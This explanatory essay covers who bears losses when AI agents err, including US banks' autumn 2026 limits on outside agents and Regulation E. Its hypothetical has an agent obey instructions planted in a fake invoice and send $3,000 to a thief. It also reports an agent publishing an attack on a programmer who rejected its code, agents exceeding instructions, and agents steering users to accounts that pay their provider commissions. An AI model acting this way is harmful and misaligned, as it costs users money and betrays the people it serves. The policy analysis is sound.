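Zhu is more optimistic. He points out that cyber insurers also began without much claims history and estimated losses from imagined scenarios. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, which is too slow for AI. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, partly to give insurers the figures they lack. This seems the most useful of its proposals, because better figures would help whether or not insurers regulate well. CSIS also acknowledges that insurers answer to their owners, not to the public. They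 have no reason to prevent harms that nobody can claim for.

Some harms, such as the exposure of private letters, have no obvious price. Hua, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people have no agreed way to put a monetary value on harms to privacy. A fixed payout avoids the need to measure each person's distress, but it pays the same amount whether the leak revealed someone's medical history or their lunch plans. It may still be a good deterrent. A provider that would owe $500 to each of 1,000 users stands to lose $500,000 if their letters leak, which gives it a reason to protect them even if the payments do little to repair the harm.

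Other promises are too vague for anyone to judge easily. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues limit their system to rules that software can check, so it can enforce a rule against sending money to a particular account but not one against sending money to people the user dislikes. They also describe an agent, allegedly built with OpenClaw, that published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. A record could show what the agent published, but nobody could use a simple rule to decide whether the article was defamatory.

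Users probably most want the agent to promise to act in their interest, but that promise is even vaguer. *Insured Agents* and the Agentic Risk Standard leave such disputes to a verifier or evaluator, who may have to read the whole conversation and decide what the user meant. Reviewing a £15 overcharge on a coat this way could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

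## Banks, users and AI providers dispute who bears the loss

Households still have almost no way to insure against an AI agent's mistakes. When an agent sends money to a thief and nobody can recover it, the user, the AI provider or the bank usually bears the loss. In autumn 2026 several large American banks limited what outside agents could do in customers' accounts. Some then changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever the agents did there.

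### Blocked logins and new terms

*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, announced on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Citi and the brokerage Charles Schwab described similar limits within the same week.

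A month earlier Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and gives advice about money. Its users can link their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. Schwab was soon blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

The banks still allow some access by software. Citi lets customers give some open-banking companies read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan told Hong that it blocks agents that log in with a customer's own details but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through an open-banking company. This distinction is reasonable, given the weaknesses of shared passwords.

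In November Citi rewrote its online agreement. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that customers are now responsible for what outside agents do on their behalf. The South Korean article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes the new section in more detail. If a customer gives an agent her login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it misunderstands her or exceeds its limits. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against her instructions. If the login details leak, Citi also treats anything someone else does with them as authorised. These terms apply unless the law provides otherwise.

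PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning that week. Under Wells Fargo's online terms, in force since 24 November, customers authorise every transaction their human or AI agents make, including those they did not want.

Citi's position builds on an earlier version of Citibank's *Terms & Conditions*, in which customers promised not to let anyone else use their login codes. Citibank would treat any access with valid codes as authorised, "regardless of the identity of the individual who is actually accessing the system". The November section explicitly applies this to AI agents and states that the customer is also responsible for leaks and misunderstandings.

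### Safer accounts or cheaper deposits

The banks give security and unclear liability as their reasons. Bank of America says it will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for a payment an AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. It is working with agent companies so that customers don't lose track of funds an agent has moved. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risk of sharing their login details.

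There is little public evidence of losses so far. CBS News reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the news site Axios found that some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this. Hong mentions that criminals allegedly used three AI agents to break into at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents worked for the criminals, so banning customers' own assistants would not have stopped them.

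The banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. American current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in a current account earns about $10 a year and could earn $400 at 4%, but many people never get round to moving the money. An agent could move it every night and bring back enough to pay the bills.

Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, on what this could cost banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. That is probably near the upper end of the possible cost, because customers would still keep some money at hand and not all of them would use an agent.

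The accusation that banks are protecting their deposits has some basis, because lenders themselves raised the danger to those deposits with regulators. JPMorgan is also building its own cash-moving service, Smart Cash. However, the banks still let authorised apps read balances, so an assistant can tell a customer that she could earn more elsewhere, though she has to move the money herself.

Both motives lead to the same policy, so the policy can't show which one matters more. A better test would be whether a bank lets a well-tested agent send money to a rival bank when the customer approves each transfer. Scalable Capital, a German bank, allows something close to this for investments. Customers can place trades through ChatGPT or Claude but must approve each one, and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money.

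If customers bear every loss from an agent under the new terms, banks can no longer cite their own liability as a reason to block agents, though they may still want to protect customers from losing their savings.

### Transfers by someone the customer trusted

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who loses her bank card and reports it within two business days of finding out owes at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit rises to $500, and she can lose more if a theft appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

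The protection depends on how 12 CFR 1005.2(m) defines an "unauthorized" transfer. Someone other than the customer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the customer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that transfers by that person were no longer authorised.

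Backbase's *AI in banking* uses the example of a man who gives a friend his payment card to buy a sandwich. The friend buys a Tesla instead, and the man can't ask the bank for his money back. The rule resembles apparent authority because the person who chose the delegate bears the loss until they warn the other party.

The rule makes sense for friends and relatives. The bank can't know that the card was lent only to buy a sandwich, and it would have trouble telling a real betrayal from a false claim by two friends who plan to split the refund. The rule fits AI agents less well, because a customer may choose an agent carefully and give it clear limits, and the agent may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

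### A deceived agent sends $3,000

Suppose Nadia gives an AI agent her bank login so it can pay her bills. The agent reads an email that looks like a builder's invoice but contains planted instructions, and it sends $3,000 to a thief through the bank's ordinary electronic bill-payment service. Nadia calls the bank the next morning, but the thief has already withdrawn the money.

On the most natural reading of Regulation E, she loses all $3,000, because she gave the agent the means of access and had not yet told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized. If she had done so the day before, the bank would have to bear the loss. She loses the same $3,000 under Citi's new terms.

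They do make a difference if a thief breaks into the provider's computers, copies Nadia's password and sends the $3,000 himself. She never gave the thief anything, so the transfer is probably unauthorised under Regulation E:

| Rule | The agent falls for a fake invoice | A thief uses a login that leaked from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, on its most natural reading | Nadia loses $3,000 | Nadia loses up to $50 and the bank at least $2,950 |
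| Citi's November terms, taken literally | Nadia loses $3,000 | Nadia loses $3,000 |
| A rule that makes the provider liable | The provider loses $3,000, if it can pay | The provider loses $3,000, if it can pay |

A customer cannot sign away her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. Citi's terms make an exception for applicable law, so the $50 limit would probably still apply after a leak. If so, the terms are least likely to be enforceable in the cases where they would change the result most. But a customer who reads that she is responsible for a hacker's actions may not realise she still has a claim.

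### What the law leaves open

No court or regulator seems to have applied any of this to an AI agent. The official interpretation of Regulation E uses relatives and colleagues as its examples, according to 송. It is not obvious how to extend those examples to software.

Regulation E's exception covers a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which an AI agent is not. A court could treat the provider as the person with access, or it could treat the agent as Nadia's tool, in which case she started the transfer herself and has no claim. The second reading seems more likely for OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, because there may be no company that ever held her password.

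Nadia's lawyer would argue that the thief started the transfer by writing the planted instructions. Regulation E already protects a customer when a thief tricks her into giving up her card or code. However, this thief never got Nadia's password. He tricked the agent that had it, which is closer to tricking the friend with the sandwich money.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers for financial companies expect lawsuits over such cases. Officials had privately welcomed the October limits but thought the law on authorising software to make payments might need clarifying. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says that by 7 December regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair to customers.

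### Arguments for making each party pay

The **user** chooses the agent, decides what it can access and benefits from its work. If she has to pay for its mistakes, she has a reason to set a low spending limit and keep her savings in another account. But she can't inspect the model or fix its vulnerability to planted text. She also may not be able to give the bank useful instructions. A householder can tell the grocer that her housekeeper may spend only £100, but telling a bank about an agent's spending limit doesn't help if the bank ignores it.

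The provider knows much more about how its agent fails than its users do, and it can repair a fault for every user at once. If it has to reimburse users for their losses, it has a reason to pay for safeguards. If users bear the losses, it has that reason only if enough of them notice that another agent is safer and switch to it.

If providers had to cover every loss, a user would have less reason to set a $500 limit. Providers would also charge more, and small ones might leave the market or be unable to pay when one fault hits thousands of users. Leaving the user with the first $50 or $100 of each loss, much as Regulation E does after a card theft, would give her some reason to be careful.

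The **bank** is well placed to stop the payment. It can hold an unusual transfer, ask the customer to confirm it and sometimes recover the money from the receiving bank. It can also spread the losses over millions of customers. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives the bank holding the thief's account a reason to check its customers.

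American banks reply that they did not choose the agent and can't see what its user asked for. Their fraud checks look for signs that someone other than the customer is using an account. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these checks suit human customers better than software that uses a customer's login. A bank that had to cover every loss caused by a deceived agent would also have a strong reason to block all agents, including the good ones.

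A **merchant** can be asked to bear the loss only when the payee is a real business. If Nadia's agent buys boots in the wrong size, the shop can resell them, so reversing the sale costs little. If the agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, reversing the sale costs the airline more, and the airline can't know that she wanted to travel on Thursday. It may be fairest to hold merchants to any limits that an agent shows them, such as the maximum price in a signed mandate, but not to the user's private instructions.

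The strongest case for recovering Nadia's $3,000 is against the provider, because only the provider could have made the agent better at recognising planted text. She need not sue the provider herself, since her bank could refund her and then recover the money from it, much as European open-banking rules require when a payment firm is at fault. She would be repaid within days, and the loss would still fall on the company that could have prevented it. This would work only if the bank could identify the provider and the provider had money or insurance.

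### Product liability and state law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if the victim doesn't prove they were at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the victim to prove. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes just because an attacker contributed to the harm, which could matter a lot after a prompt injection.

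However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm. It covers the loss of personal data files, so a user could claim if her agent deleted her family photographs, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, such as a professor's lecture notes. It also excludes purely financial loss and a breach of privacy on its own, so it would not cover Nadia's $3,000 or a confidential letter sent to the wrong person, although other laws might help. Free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt, so users of some personal agents will have no manufacturer to sue.

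American victims depend more on state law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If an agent orders the wrong boots, its user may therefore have to pay for them. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. It is unclear whether this covers a mistake by the customer's own software.

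Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss when one party to a contract sues the other for negligence. Nadia might then have to rely on her contract, which the AI provider wrote and which may limit what the provider owes her.

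The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for dealing with harm from AI. Lawsuits let judges look at what actually went wrong, so legislators don't have to predict it. But they are poorly suited to a $3,000 loss, because a lawyer could easily cost more than that and the technical evidence would be hard to present without one. The provider might also repay a few determined users without fixing the fault. One lawsuit on behalf of thousands of users would be a greater threat to the provider, unless those users have all agreed to settle disputes individually in private arbitration.

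### Duties of loyalty

The agent in Nadia's case was deceived while trying to act in her interest, but an agent can also put its provider's interests ahead of the user's. A Stanford policy brief on AI agents' conflicts of interest argues for imposing duties of loyalty on providers.

The idle deposits show why a user might want a duty of loyalty. Suppose Nadia asks an agent to move $20,000 to a better savings account. One account pays 4.5%, while another pays 4% and gives the agent's provider a commission. If the agent picks the second, she loses $100 a year and will probably never find out, because 4% is so much more than the 0.1% she earned before. Regulation E doesn't help her, since she wanted the transfer. A claim for carelessness would also be difficult, because the account is a good one. A duty of loyalty would address the commission directly.

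The same duty should apply to a bank's own assistant. A bank has a reason to build one that rarely mentions rivals' interest rates. If banks exclude outside agents and offer only their own assistants, customers will have nothing to compare those assistants with.

Cheong and co-authors object that AI agents lack the qualities that make it safe to delegate to people. Fiduciary law developed for people, who can understand loyalty and feel ashamed of a betrayal. A solicitor who cheats a client can lose her licence, her income and her friends' respect. She may also refuse a dishonest order from her employer. An AI agent has no licence or income to lose, and it may not recognise a dishonest order.

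This is a strong objection to treating the software itself as the fiduciary. It is weaker against a duty on the provider, which has money and a reputation and decides whether to accept commissions. The AI AGENT Act puts the duty on the provider. A provider can easily refuse commissions, but it can't guarantee that a model will never favour one bank because of something in its training data. A duty of loyalty would therefore be most useful against payments and incentives that an investigator can find in a company's accounts.

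### Who decides whether an agent may use an account

The dispute over losses is also about access, because whoever expects to bear the losses wants to decide who can use the account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should make that decision. It defines a **delegation right** as an account holder's right to have software act in her name, doing only what she is already allowed to do herself. She must be able to revoke the software's authority.

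They compare three arrangements. Under **platform control**, the bank or website can refuse any automated helper, as JPMorgan did in October. Under **user control**, it must admit any agent the user authorises. Under **certified delegation**, it can refuse agents unless they meet a standard, which would cover things such as security, records and respect for the user's limits.

The case against platform control rests on what economists call **hold-up**. Users and providers have to spend time and money adapting an agent to a particular bank, and that work is worth little elsewhere. Once they have done it, the bank can demand a share of the benefit by threatening to block the agent. Users and providers can foresee this, so they invest too little.

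User control removes this threat but gives the provider too little reason to prevent harm from a careless agent, because some of that harm falls on the bank or other customers. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows both problems. Suppose an agent costs $40 to set up and would be worth $100 to its user and provider. Without a $10 safeguard, it would cause $20 of harm, of which the provider would bear only $5.

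| Arrangement | What happens | Total benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | The bank would demand $70 for access, leaving $30 to cover the $40 set-up cost, so nobody builds the agent | $0 |
| User control | The provider skips the safeguard, because $10 is more than the $5 it would save | $100 − $40 − $20 = $40 |
| Certified delegation | The agent needs the safeguard to get access, so the provider buys it | $100 − $40 − $10 = $50 |

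Certification would be worse than user control if the safeguard cost $25, because requiring it would reduce the total to $35. Zhang and Xu likewise conclude that user control is more attractive when most of the value comes from what the user and the agent's developer contribute, and platform control is more attractive when an agent could seriously harm privacy, security or other people. Their simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate the size of these effects for real banks.

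An AI agent might reasonably face different requirements for different actions on a bank account. Reading a balance puts little at risk except the customer's privacy, so her consent could be enough. Sending $3,000 to a new payee is much harder to undo, which is a good reason to require certification and perhaps her approval as well. A blanket ban on agents that can move money is harder to justify, particularly if the bank offers a similar service itself.

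Certified delegation also requires the bank to recognise the agent, which is difficult if the agent logs in with Nadia's password. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service software, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. JPMorgan would then have no technical reason to treat a certified Muse like an unknown program with a copied password.

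If the bank has to cover the loss when a certified agent pays a fake invoice, it will press for a standard so strict that hardly any agent can meet it. If the customer has to cover it, neither the provider nor the certifier loses anything directly when an unsafe agent is certified. Requiring certified providers to repay such losses, and to carry insurance for them, would give the bank less reason to keep agents out and the provider more reason to make them safe.
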